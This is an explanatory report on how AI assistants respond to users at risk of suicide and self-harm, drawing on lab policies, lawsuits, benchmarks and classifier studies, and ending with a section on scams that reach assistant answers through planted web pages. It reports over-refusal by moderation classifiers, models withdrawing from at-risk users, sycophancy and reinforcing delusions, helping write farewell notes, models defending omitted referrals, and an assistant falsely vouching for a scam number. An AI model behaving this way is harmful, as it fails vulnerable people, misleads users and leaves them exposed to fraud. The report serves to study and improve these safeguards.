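| Controlled | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

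(The figures for helpfulness do not add up to 100% because reviewers could call a tie.)

The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A model that has learned to leave out detail tends to leave some out even when it misjudges the request.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own method, though it used outside human reviewers. The automated helpfulness scale also favors the new training when prompts are malicious, because a bare refusal scores 1 out of 4, the lowest mark, while a reply that adds safety advice or alternatives scores 2 or 3. In the controlled comparison, scores on those prompts rose by more than one point, partly because of this scoring rule.

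The larger limitation for a person at risk is that self-harm is not among the reported categories, which are illicit behavior, erotic content, hate and sensitive personal information. Safe completion withholds detail, so it suits requests where the detail is dangerous better than those where the danger comes from the state of the person asking. In the latter case, the useful part of the formula is indirect helpfulness, which a grader would need clinical judgment to score well. OpenAI worked separately on these conversations with more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the resulting update reduced replies that fell short of the company's desired behavior by 65% to 80%.

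### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version gives self-harm instructions as an example of a harmful request and allows either refusal or safe completion. It also directs the model to default to inaction when two of its most fundamental rules conflict, though inaction can also have consequences in a conversation about suicide.

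On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are honesty with transparency, care, support for human agency, and minimizing harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the reason for the change is that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to people's circumstances and following relevant professional norms. A new subsection covers the use of earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend.

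All of this suits the farewell letter, where the danger shows only in context.

The emphasis on human agency, however, favours complying with the user's request. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this risks paternalism. The model should raise what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The approach works for emails because a mistake is usually survivable. Someone in a suicidal crisis may also regret their decision if they survive, but a warning followed by compliance is not enough for them, so the limits on harm have to take priority.

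Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz finds the red lines and the order of authority essentially unchanged, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. If he is right, the Spec gives a developer deciding how to handle farewell letters sound priorities but little help in applying them. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. It has also published separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

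### When the assistant withdraws

Rewarding a model only for safety would encourage short, closed replies about suicide, because a reply that says very little is unlikely to break a rule. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found this kind of pattern in OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Clinicians wrote and validated a guide for rating replies, based on principles of ethical communication with people at risk. Forty-three volunteers, all practicing therapists or trainees, then helped assess the model's replies in conversations where the user expressed at least one risk factor.

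As users gave more signals of risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. If someone admits something frightening and the listener closes the subject, that person may feel dismissed or abandoned and be less willing to tell anyone else. The model's replies also varied with the risk factor the user mentioned, so two people in similar danger might have received quite different responses.

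Judd and colleagues studied one model, OLMo-2-32b, and suggest only that others may behave the same way. It dates from 2025 and is far weaker than the models behind the main consumer products. Recent tests by the research organization Transluce found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis, though they have more trouble with creative writing and roleplay. OLMo is still useful to study because its developer has published its training data and code, so researchers can look for the cause of the withdrawal. If it comes from safety training, more training of the same kind could make it worse.

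A moderation classifier can also cut a conversation short if the developer blocks whatever it flags. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often that might happen in therapy, where suicide, abuse and anger are normal subjects. They ran 258 transcripts of counselling between humans through three classifiers. OpenAI's flagged 2% and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, so blocking on either would have interrupted few sessions.

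Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of these conversations. About nine-tenths of those flags came from its "Specialized Advice" category, which treats medical, legal and financial advice as unsafe. A developer who turned every flag into a refusal would have stopped about a quarter of the conversations because a counsellor had given advice. Without that category, the rate would have been about 3%, close to the rates for the other two classifiers. The over-refusal comes from the content policy, and removing the category would reduce it more than any change of threshold.

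The three classifiers also missed most of the exchanges that the researchers had labelled as harmful. Recall was 9% for OpenAI's, 3% for Google's and 34% for Meta's Llama Guard. Llama Guard's balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, was only 0.51, which implies that it also flagged about 33% of the harmless exchanges. Its flags therefore did almost nothing to distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones. A small model that Kim and colleagues trained for the task reached a recall of 51%, but it flagged about 35% of the harmless exchanges.

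The labels are not very reliable. Two of the researchers made them, with fair but imperfect agreement on the first 25 transcripts, and the study describes the labelled harm sometimes as content in OpenAI's categories and sometimes as inappropriate remarks by the therapist. Even so, the general result is that using these classifiers to decide when an assistant should stop talking would interrupt some good conversations and allow many bad ones to continue.

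### The case for refusing

An assistant should still refuse some requests. There is no useful partial version of instructions for self-harm, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for them. A firm rule also doesn't depend on the model correctly guessing whether the user is a novelist, and it leaves less room for the model to justify an exception hours into a conversation.

The two possible errors also differ in severity. If the assistant wrongly refuses a hospice patient, the patient can still write the letter without it or ask a nurse, but if it wrongly helps a suicidal person, that person may die. This is a strong argument for refusing to provide something dangerous, but a weaker one for ending the conversation, because a person may also die if the assistant abandons them.

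Much of the disagreement narrows once declining a request is distinguished from abandoning the person. An assistant can say that it won't write the letter and, in the same reply, ask what has happened today. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes this approach to harmful requests in general. Its method doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but when the model refuses, it gives a reason and offers a constructive alternative. Safe-completion training also keeps refusal as one of its three kinds of reply.

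People still disagree about how long an assistant should keep talking to someone who repeatedly returns to suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, argue that ChatGPT should have stopped. In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in October 2025, they allege that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required a plain refusal on self-harm. They say the company replaced this rule in May 2024, shortly before it released the model their son used, with an instruction to stay in the conversation and give the user space to feel heard. They say this change kept their vulnerable son talking to ChatGPT.

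Judd and colleagues' clinicians also recommend staying in the conversation. The two positions are compatible if a supportive reply leads the user towards other people, but they conflict if it becomes a substitute for them. Nobody has good evidence on which happens more often. Researchers usually rate the replies and do not find out what happened to the users. Partnership on AI lists measuring the outcomes that matter among the field's open problems.

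### Flags that lead to nothing

The Raine family's original complaint, filed in August 2025, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. The family alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025, and that the company did not end the conversations, tell his parents or bring in a person.

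If these figures are right, a system that acted only on scores above 0.9 would still have had 23 occasions to act, so the threshold was not the problem. The developer had apparently not connected the score to any action beyond the model's own reply.

A single high score is weak evidence, as the base-rate calculation showed, and could easily come from a novelist or a nurse. Hundreds of flags from one account over four months are much stronger evidence. To use them, a system has to count each user's flags and respond differently as the count grows, rather than score each message in isolation.

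OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the full chat history showed the assistant directing him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. It also said he had violated its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing safety measures.

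Both accounts of the referrals and flags could be accurate, because an assistant may recommend a helpline 100 times while the company does nothing else. If the user still hasn't called after ten referrals, that suggests referrals aren't working, and the eleventh reply should be different. Here the assistant allegedly kept giving referrals instead of any stronger response, the reverse of the failure in DistressBench, described earlier, where models recognized distress but gave no referral.

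### Bringing in someone the user knows

OpenAI has since added stronger responses. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can receive an alert if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. Trusted Contact, introduced in May 2026, offers a similar alert for adults. ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify their contact, encourages them to reach out to that person themselves and suggests ways to begin. The notice to the contact links to expert advice on handling the conversation. OpenAI concedes that a notice may not always reflect what the user is going through.

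The feature is available only for personal accounts, and each account can have one contact. OpenAI states on its help page that the feature is not an emergency service or a crisis response system. The target time for the review is up to an hour, which is too slow for an emergency, so the feature is better suited to someone who is getting worse over days than to someone who plans to act in the next twenty minutes.

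NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes an informal test of how users learn about the feature, Trusted Contact. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, already used ChatGPT and had never received a notice about it, nor had her editor or several other users they asked. In September 2026 her colleague Megan Lim signed up as a new user, and nothing in the set-up mentioned the feature. When Lim asked about it by voice, the chatbot said it could see no such feature and suggested she was thinking of another app. After Chatterjee insisted, it confirmed that the feature existed and that users had to turn it on in the settings.

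OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations, which may explain part of the confusion. In typed conversations, the company said, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when it detects suicidal thoughts and serious distress. One new user speaking to a voice assistant is a very small test, but it reveals a timing problem. Because the contact must first accept an invitation, a person who learns of the feature only during a crisis may get no benefit from it that night. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that offering the feature to everyone before an emergency would be ideal.

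Other specialists were divided. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention non-profit, found the steps simple when she tried them. In her organization's focus groups, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts said they would like to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot's suggestion would persuade people who have never told anyone. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, which makes it hard to name somebody to call.

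An opt-in feature may therefore reach the people who already accept help and miss many of those who most need it. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. A company could easily reduce the problem by offering the feature at sign-up, much as a doctor's office asks new patients for an emergency contact.

### What California and New York require

Two American states require some response from companion chatbots, which are systems that keep up a personal relationship with the user. Under New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, operators must make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer those users to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours during continued use that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

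California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referral to a crisis service, and operators must publish it. They must also remind minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Both laws exempt chatbots that only handle customer service.

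These laws address flags that lead to no action by requiring a referral after detection, but they do much less about the referral's quality. The reply that Saltz and Leibowicz criticized, with its apology and web address, might well satisfy the requirement if the address led to a crisis service. Counting referrals would also make a company that shows one person a banner 100 times look more active than one that gets that person to call once. Partnership on AI warns that rules in different places may contradict each other or lack supporting evidence.

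The table below suggests responses for common situations. These suggestions are judgments based on the evidence above, because no trial has compared how users fared after each type of response.

| Situation | Response | Main mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A factual question about suicide, with no sign of personal risk | Answer it, perhaps with a helpline | Refusing basic information |
| A scene in a novel that involves suicide | Help with the scene and leave out details of method | Treating the label "fiction" as proof that there is no risk |
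| A farewell letter with no warning signs | Ask about the occasion, then help | Assuming the worst of an emigrant or a hospice patient |
| A farewell letter after signs of despair | Hold back the letter, ask directly about suicide, show a helpline, and route to a stronger model | Declining and ending the conversation |
| A request for self-harm instructions | Refuse the instructions, keep talking, and show a helpline | Giving a "general" version of the instructions |
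| A plan for the next few hours | Urge the user to call emergency services or a crisis line now, and start human review at the same time | Waiting for the review before responding |
| Repeated flags over days or weeks | Send to human review and alert the trusted contact or linked parent, if there is one | Repeating a referral that the user has ignored |

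## Where guardrails fail people at risk of self-harm

Current assistants usually reply carefully when a user tells them outright about a plan to die by suicide. They are less reliable when the user only hints at the danger, raises the subject after hours of conversation, or asks for help with a story about suicide.

### What has improved

According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, a 2025 RAND study asked three models from 2024 a set of 30 questions and collected 9,000 responses. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly more often than low-risk ones, 78% of the time compared with 73%.

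The broadest evidence on newer models comes from an evaluation that Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit, published in August 2026. It covered 77 model variants that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce wrote profiles for 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and deliberately made many of them difficult cases. These users held more than 50,000 conversations with the assistants, and automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviors.

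More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviors. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven, which Transluce identified during the work, are less clear-cut. One of them is willingness to write fiction about suicide.

The newer models almost never endorsed suicide or helped a user carry it out, and they connected users with human support more often than their predecessors. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

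That is a large improvement, but rates vary widely among the newest models, and one at 36% still feeds the delusion or mania in more than a third of these conversations. The rates aren't estimates of how often this happens to real users, because Transluce chose so many hard cases. Transluce could test the older models only through their APIs, because their makers had removed them from the consumer apps, where they may have behaved differently.

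To help make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce therefore relied on companies whose products it was grading. It has published a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In Axios' news report *Study*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic responded to the evaluation without disputing any of its findings. OpenAI said the results showed "encouraging progress" and that it had more work underway. Google's Megan Jones Bell said Gemini continues to improve. Anthropic said such reports help it see where its safeguards hold up and where they could be better.

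### Danger that the user never states

Most people at risk do not say so, and the models are worse at noticing the risk when they don't. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026), a study in *JMIR Mental Health*, tested five models on 2,046 user messages selected from 239,000 in 12 public datasets. The messages covered six kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and violent thoughts. Each model answered every message three times, and an automated judge rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using a protocol that psychologists had designed.

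GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often. GPT-5 nano is one of OpenAI's smallest models, so a model doesn't have to be large to respond safely. But all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly, relied on formulaic replies, and often misjudged the user's situation.

The five models in this study, all from 2024 or 2025, received each message alone, with no earlier conversation or system prompt. Even a clinician might not know how to interpret a single ambiguous line. The results are therefore good evidence that a single hint is easy to miss, but weaker evidence about how an assistant would respond after talking with someone for an hour.

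mpathic, a Seattle company, gave the models more context. For the suicide part of its mPACT benchmark, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, with both explicit and subtle expressions of risk. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score among six major models, while GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of mpathic, said that almost all of the models struggled with the more nuanced signals.

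They did worse on eating disorders, where the signs often appeared in talk of dieting, discipline or fitness. A user who asks for help with a stricter diet appears to be looking after their health. Schlosser's explanation is that training for helpfulness inclines a model to agree with the user, which becomes dangerous when the user's goal is harmful. A more sensitive self-harm classifier probably wouldn't help much, since nothing in the request looks like self-harm.

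GeekWire reported that models across the benchmark generally avoided harm and often noticed distress, but their responses fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate. mpathic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because leading AI labs pay it to improve their models in such conversations. It describes itself as working directly with these labs in its press release, *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026). Newer versions have since replaced both models that mpathic praised.

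Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, described the same weakness in chatbots that teenagers use. Its testers used the term "missed breadcrumbs" for the signs that the chatbots failed to detect. The chatbots looked for medical explanations, followed up an unimportant detail, or kept giving general advice when they should have urged the teenager to get professional help.

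Over the course of a conversation, a teenager might mention that they have stopped seeing their friends, then that they have given away a guitar they loved, then that they can't sleep. Each remark could have an innocent explanation, but together they should prompt a direct question about suicide. Common Sense Media attributes failures to make such connections partly to chatbots processing each message independently. That is true of a filter that checks single messages, but the assistant's model normally receives the earlier conversation along with each new message, so it probably had all three remarks and failed to connect them. The developer therefore has to give the filter more of the conversation and train the model to use what it already receives.

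The way developers test their models may partly explain the gap. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) observes that most mental-health evaluations have focused on emergencies. The company developed its own benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts to cover a wider range of conversations, such as those about everyday stress or a difficult relationship. If developers have mostly measured replies to stated danger, those replies may well have improved the most.

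### Risk that builds over a long conversation

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, the model correctly gives a hotline number when a user mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages it gives an answer that goes against the safeguards.

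A plausible reason is that the model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own replies. After 100 warm and agreeable answers, another one is the most likely continuation, even if the user's latest message needs a firmer response. Schlosser also told Axios that the quality of advice tends to decline in long conversations.

Long conversations would go wrong more often even if the model never got worse, simply because it has more chances to make a mistake. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt (99.3% for single messages and 60% for long conversations) allow a rough check of how much this matters. If every reply had an independent 99.3% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all 20 replies in a conversation were acceptable would be

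0.993^20 ≈ 87%

This figure would fall to 60% after about 73 replies. Unless Anthropic's test conversations were that long, the accumulated chance of failure doesn't explain the whole drop. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic graded the two tests by different standards and the simulated users may have raised harder subjects later in the conversations.

Scale AI tried to measure the decline directly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counselors. On average, the models earned 74.2% of the available marks when the user sent one message and 68.5% when the user sent several (nearly always three).

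Rein and colleagues do not claim that the extra turns caused the difference, since the longer conversations may have been harder or had more demanding marking schemes. To find where the replies went wrong, they had asked clinicians to label each turn, but the clinicians agreed with one another barely more often than chance would predict, so the team withdrew that analysis.

They also released 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fail. Eighteen of the 20 contained at least one violation. In 15, the model was sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering the user when it shouldn't have. It encouraged emotional dependency in 10 and reinforced psychosis in 10. Because the testers were looking for failures and the labels cover whole conversations, the results don't show how often an ordinary user would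 encounter one or after how many messages.

There is good reason to believe that long conversations are more dangerous, but nobody has established how quickly the danger rises, so a fixed rule, such as checking in with the user after 50 messages, would be a guess. Most tests are also far shorter than the conversations that worry clinicians and families. DistressBench typically allows the user three messages, whereas the Raine complaint describes months of use.

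### Requests framed as a task

When newer models still did something worrying in Transluce's tests, they often treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, they helped with creative writing even when the details suggested that the story was about the user's own suicide. In the few conversations where a model gave practical help with preparing for death, it also tended to treat the request as a task, for instance by helping to write farewell notes to loved ones.

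Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task". During the research, a friend showed Schwettmann suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them. It included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

A novelist may need a convincing scene about suicide, and a blanket refusal would obstruct a lot of legitimate writing. But a novelist doesn't usually need to know how their own friends would react. If the main character has the user's job and family, or if the user asks how an actual person would take the news, the assistant has reason to ask how the user is. A content policy could list such overlaps as warning signs, but the assistant would need context to notice them, because it usually can't tell from the story alone whether a name belongs to a real person.

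According to Axios, the results showed that most models were too willing to help with such requests. Transluce is more cautious and calls this kind of creative writing a gray area. Many people write about dark feelings without being in danger, and some find that it helps, so a high rate of assistance with fiction doesn't show how many people were harmed. Farewell notes are a clearer problem when the user has already shown signs of despair, because the assistant may then be helping them prepare for suicide.

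### Help and harm in the same reply

Older models often produced harmful content without expressing concern. Axios reported that newer ones are more likely to express concern and still produce the content. A model may urge the user to seek support and then write a story about suicide anyway, or express concern while supporting a delusion. This is an improvement because the user at least sees where to find help, but it also makes the failure harder to detect.

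*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a large study by RAND and several universities, gives an idea of how often this happens. The researchers put 30 questions about suicide to five models, asking each question 100 times in the consumer app and 100 times through the API, for a total of 30,000 replies. Thirteen clinicians had previously rated each question by how much harm a direct answer might do.

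The models gave direct answers to 4,092 of the questions in the two highest risk groups, and 2,764 of those answers (67.5%) also referred the user to a crisis service or a professional. An automated check that counted any reply with a referral as safe would have passed all 2,764, even though a referral doesn't make the rest of the reply safe. These answers were not necessarily harmful, because "direct" means only that the reply contained specific information on the question, and Cantor and colleagues did not grade how dangerous that information was.

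A developer can avoid this mistake by using one score for whether the reply gives the user something harmful and another for whether it offers suitable support. If a single score covers both, a warm opening and a helpline number can offset content that the policy forbids.

### Distress recognized but help incomplete

Rein and colleagues report that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model had fully recognized the crisis, its reply lacked at least one step that clinicians had wanted it to take in directing the user to help. This is less alarming than the October 2026 press reports on DistressBench, described earlier, which suggested that models gave no referral in about 35% of conversations.

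Their scoring method explains the difference. Each conversation comes with its own list of criteria, about 10 on average, which a language model drafted and clinicians then revised heavily. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 20 that reflects its importance in that conversation. Three language models judge whether the assistant's last reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides. The score is

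score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose the criteria are recognizing the user's hopelessness (weight 10), calming the situation (10), giving a crisis line (15), suggesting that the user call their sister tonight (10), and not lecturing (5). A reply that does everything except mention the sister scores 40 out of 50, or 80%. It has recognized the crisis and given a crisis line, but it still counts toward the 35.3%, because it missed one of the two resource criteria. (The example is invented.)

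Across all the models and repeated runs, there were 36,337 conversations in which the model met every criterion for recognition. In 12,824 of them, it missed at least one for resources:

12,824 / 36,337 ≈ 35.3%

The team examined 200 of the 12,824 conversations to find out what these replies lacked. In 94.5% of them, the assistant had offered a route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route. If the sample is representative, the assistant never directed the user to anyone in about 2% of the cases where it recognized the crisis (5.5% of 35.3%). In about another 4%, it had offered a route earlier but left it out of the final reply, the only one counted.

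The usual failure is therefore vague or partial guidance, such as a general suggestion to talk to someone when the clinicians wanted a particular service or safety step. This still matters, because in 8% of the sample none of the help offered was adequate to the risk the user had expressed. But adding a helpline number to every reply, as the press reports imply, would leave most of the problem unsolved, since most of these assistants already give out crisis lines.

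The 35.3% also excludes conversations in which the model fell short on recognition. Running 25 models three times each on the 713 conversations that have both kinds of criteria gave 53,475 attempts, so the model missed at least one recognition criterion in about a third of attempts. Some of these misses may be disputes about style. The clinicians agreed with one another least often on recognition, because they had no common standard for whether a reply must name the distress or may simply respond to it.

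The scores by type of criterion show where the models are weak:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Respond with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognize the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Direct the user to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate the crisis | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

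The models are good at avoiding what they shouldn't do but much worse at taking the steps a crisis calls for. Several were compassionate in over 85% of cases but met fewer than half of the criteria for de-escalation. The very low figure for disclaimers is less worrying than it looks, because the drafting instructions required a disclaimer in every list of criteria, whether or not a clinician would have thought to include one.

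The median model earned 71.4% of the available marks overall, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4%. Scores ranged only from 70.0% when users were planning to harm themselves to 71.9% when they were acting on it, though a good counselor would do more as the danger grew. OLMo-2-32b withdrew when its users gave more signs of risk, but these models did not.

Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models were unable to write better replies or did not favor them. They showed 22 of the models one of their own replies beside another that met a criterion the first had missed, and asked which was the better message to send. Then they revealed the criterion and asked which reply met it. For 85% of the lost marks, the model had not preferred the reply that met the clinicians' criterion, but could identify it once told what the criterion was. When the criterion was directing users to help,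 about 39% of the models' explanations explicitly defended the omission.

This suggests that the models are capable of many of the missing steps, and that a clearer policy and matching training could produce them. It doesn't prove that the clinicians' version is always better. The models' choices depended partly on the replies' length and style, and choosing between two finished replies is different from writing one.

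Length affects the leaderboard too. Muse Spark 1.2's replies had a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and longer replies have more chances to meet each criterion. When the team adjusted for length, Muse Spark fell from first place to seventh. Someone in acute distress may not read 747 words, and no criterion measures whether they would. Scale AI sells evaluations to AI developers, but the team acknowledges these weaknesses and has released half of the conversations so that others can check the results.

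Companion chatbots, the products that the California and New York laws cover, are much more likely than general assistants to give no referral at all. HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* reports that general assistants recognized the need for professional help in 90% of their responses and referred the user to a specific resource in 73.3%. Companion chatbots recognized the need in 40% and referred the user to a specific resource in 11.1%. Fewer than half of the companion products had a content policy on self-harm.

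Even a good referral depends on the user following it. In *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, Chatterjee (2026) reported for NPR on Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her parents, her best friend or her therapist.

Assistants often advise people in distress to see a therapist. That advice would have sent Rottenberg back to the therapist she was hiding the danger from. A more useful reply to someone in her position might ask who already knows, and offer to help them work out how to tell one person that day. Nobody can know whether this would have changed what happened to her, and one case can't establish how much difference a chatbot's replies make. But her case does show a gap in the benchmarks, which check whether the assistant pointed to help but can't measure whether anyone received it.

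### What the app adds to the model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with their application programming interfaces (APIs), which outside developers use to connect to the models. Transluce found that the apps were generally no safer, apart from their resource banners, even though they add safety layers that are mostly or entirely missing from the APIs.

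If that is right, most of the protection in these conversations comes from the model's own training, and the app mainly adds a banner beside the reply. A small app built on the same model would have no banner unless its company made one, though its replies may be about as safe as those in the developer's own app.

Cantor and colleagues reached a different result in March 2026. On the questions clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the models answered directly 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time in the apps. In the next risk group, the rates were 80.1% and 48.4%. Gemini's app, however, answered slightly more questions directly than its API did.

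The two studies probably got different results because they tested different things. Cantor and colleagues asked single, blunt questions, the easiest kind for a classifier or system prompt to catch, and recorded whether the model answered. Transluce's simulated users talked for many turns, and its judges looked for 14 behaviors, several of which involve no forbidden information. The safety layers in the apps may work well against explicit questions but add little when the danger is in the context, where the models are also weakest.

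Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 complicate this explanation. The model did far better in long conversations with the claude.ai system prompt than without it, so at least one layer can make a large difference over many turns. Transluce's conclusion covered several companies' products, while Anthropic was evaluating its own. A developer can't safely assume that either result will hold for a new product, and has to test the whole system, including its prompt and filters, on the kinds of conversation its users have.

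The extra layers can also block help. Five of the questions in Cantor and colleagues' study came from people seeking support or advice for themselves or a friend. The API versions answered these directly 91.2% of the time and the apps only 72.4%. Grok accounts for nearly three-quarters of the drop. When a user said they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok gave a direct answer all 100 times through the API and not once in its app. The study counted a bare referral as an indirect answer, so some of the app's replies may still have pointed to a crisis service, but none gave the advice the user had asked for.

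Outsiders often can't tell which layer is responsible when a guardrail fails. Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts for their consumer chatbots, while OpenAI and Meta do not, and all four companies can change their apps without notice.

Rein and colleagues found that one of the models they tested returned a blank reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because the service that ran it filtered content. The blanks appeared in 34.2% of conversations that followed a pattern of escalation, in which the user became more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues gave each blank reply a score of zero, whereas a test that checked only for harmful content would have passed them all.

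## Scams that reach the answer through retrieved web pages

The traveller with the cancelled flight is at risk only because of a page the assistant retrieves. If a fraudster wrote that page, the assistant can give the traveller a false support number even if every guardrail works as its developer intended.

### From the web page to the phone call

The scam begins with a public web page that lists a fraudster's telephone number as an airline's. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant typically answers from the web. The assistant rewrites the question as search queries, and a search service returns candidate pages. A ranking component scores these pages for relevance and credibility, and a language model writes an answer from the selected passages, with citations. If a passage from the fraudster's page is selected, the answer may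 include the fraudster's number. A traveller who calls it reaches someone who sounds like an airline employee and asks for a card number.

None of the guardrails along the way has a reason to act:

| Guardrail | What it checks | Why it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The traveller's question | The question is innocent |
| Search ranking | How well each page suits the query | A page about the airline's support line suits it very well |
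| Prompt-injection defense | Whether a page contains instructions to the model | The page contains only a false fact |
| Safety training | Whether helping would cause harm | Giving out a support number is normal help |
| Output filter | Whether the reply falls under a policy category | The reply is polite, and no category covers a wrong number |
| Routing and human review | Conversations that show signs of danger | This one shows none |

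An output filter couldn't enforce a content policy rule against false contact details, because in its training examples, replies with correct details and replies with false ones would differ only in their digits.

The summary also removes clues that might have made the traveller suspicious, such as an odd web address or a clumsy layout on the fraudster's page. The number appears in the same tidy prose as the rest of the assistant's answer.

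### Deceptive content, planted instructions and invented numbers

Deceptive content is retrieved text written to fool the human reader. It is harder to detect than prompt injection, because an instruction to the model looks out of place on a page meant for people, while a fraudulent contact page looks like a real one. Retrieved text can also weaken the model's safety training or its filter, but a false phone number can fool the user without weakening either.

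Anyone can post deceptive content on public websites without access to a search index or a model. Liu and colleagues studied what an ordinary person can achieve this way. They describe such posts as "normal evidence rather than adversarial instructions".

An assistant can also give wrong information about a phone number without drawing on a web page. Willison (2024), in *Man caught in scam*, describes an early case involving Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook Messenger. A man searched Google for a Facebook support number and found one that looked suspicious. He sensibly checked it by asking Meta AI whether it was a Facebook help line. Meta AI said that it was, and that Meta listed the number as a support contact. Both statements were false, but they removed the man's doubt. The number belonged to a scammer who talked callers into installing an app.

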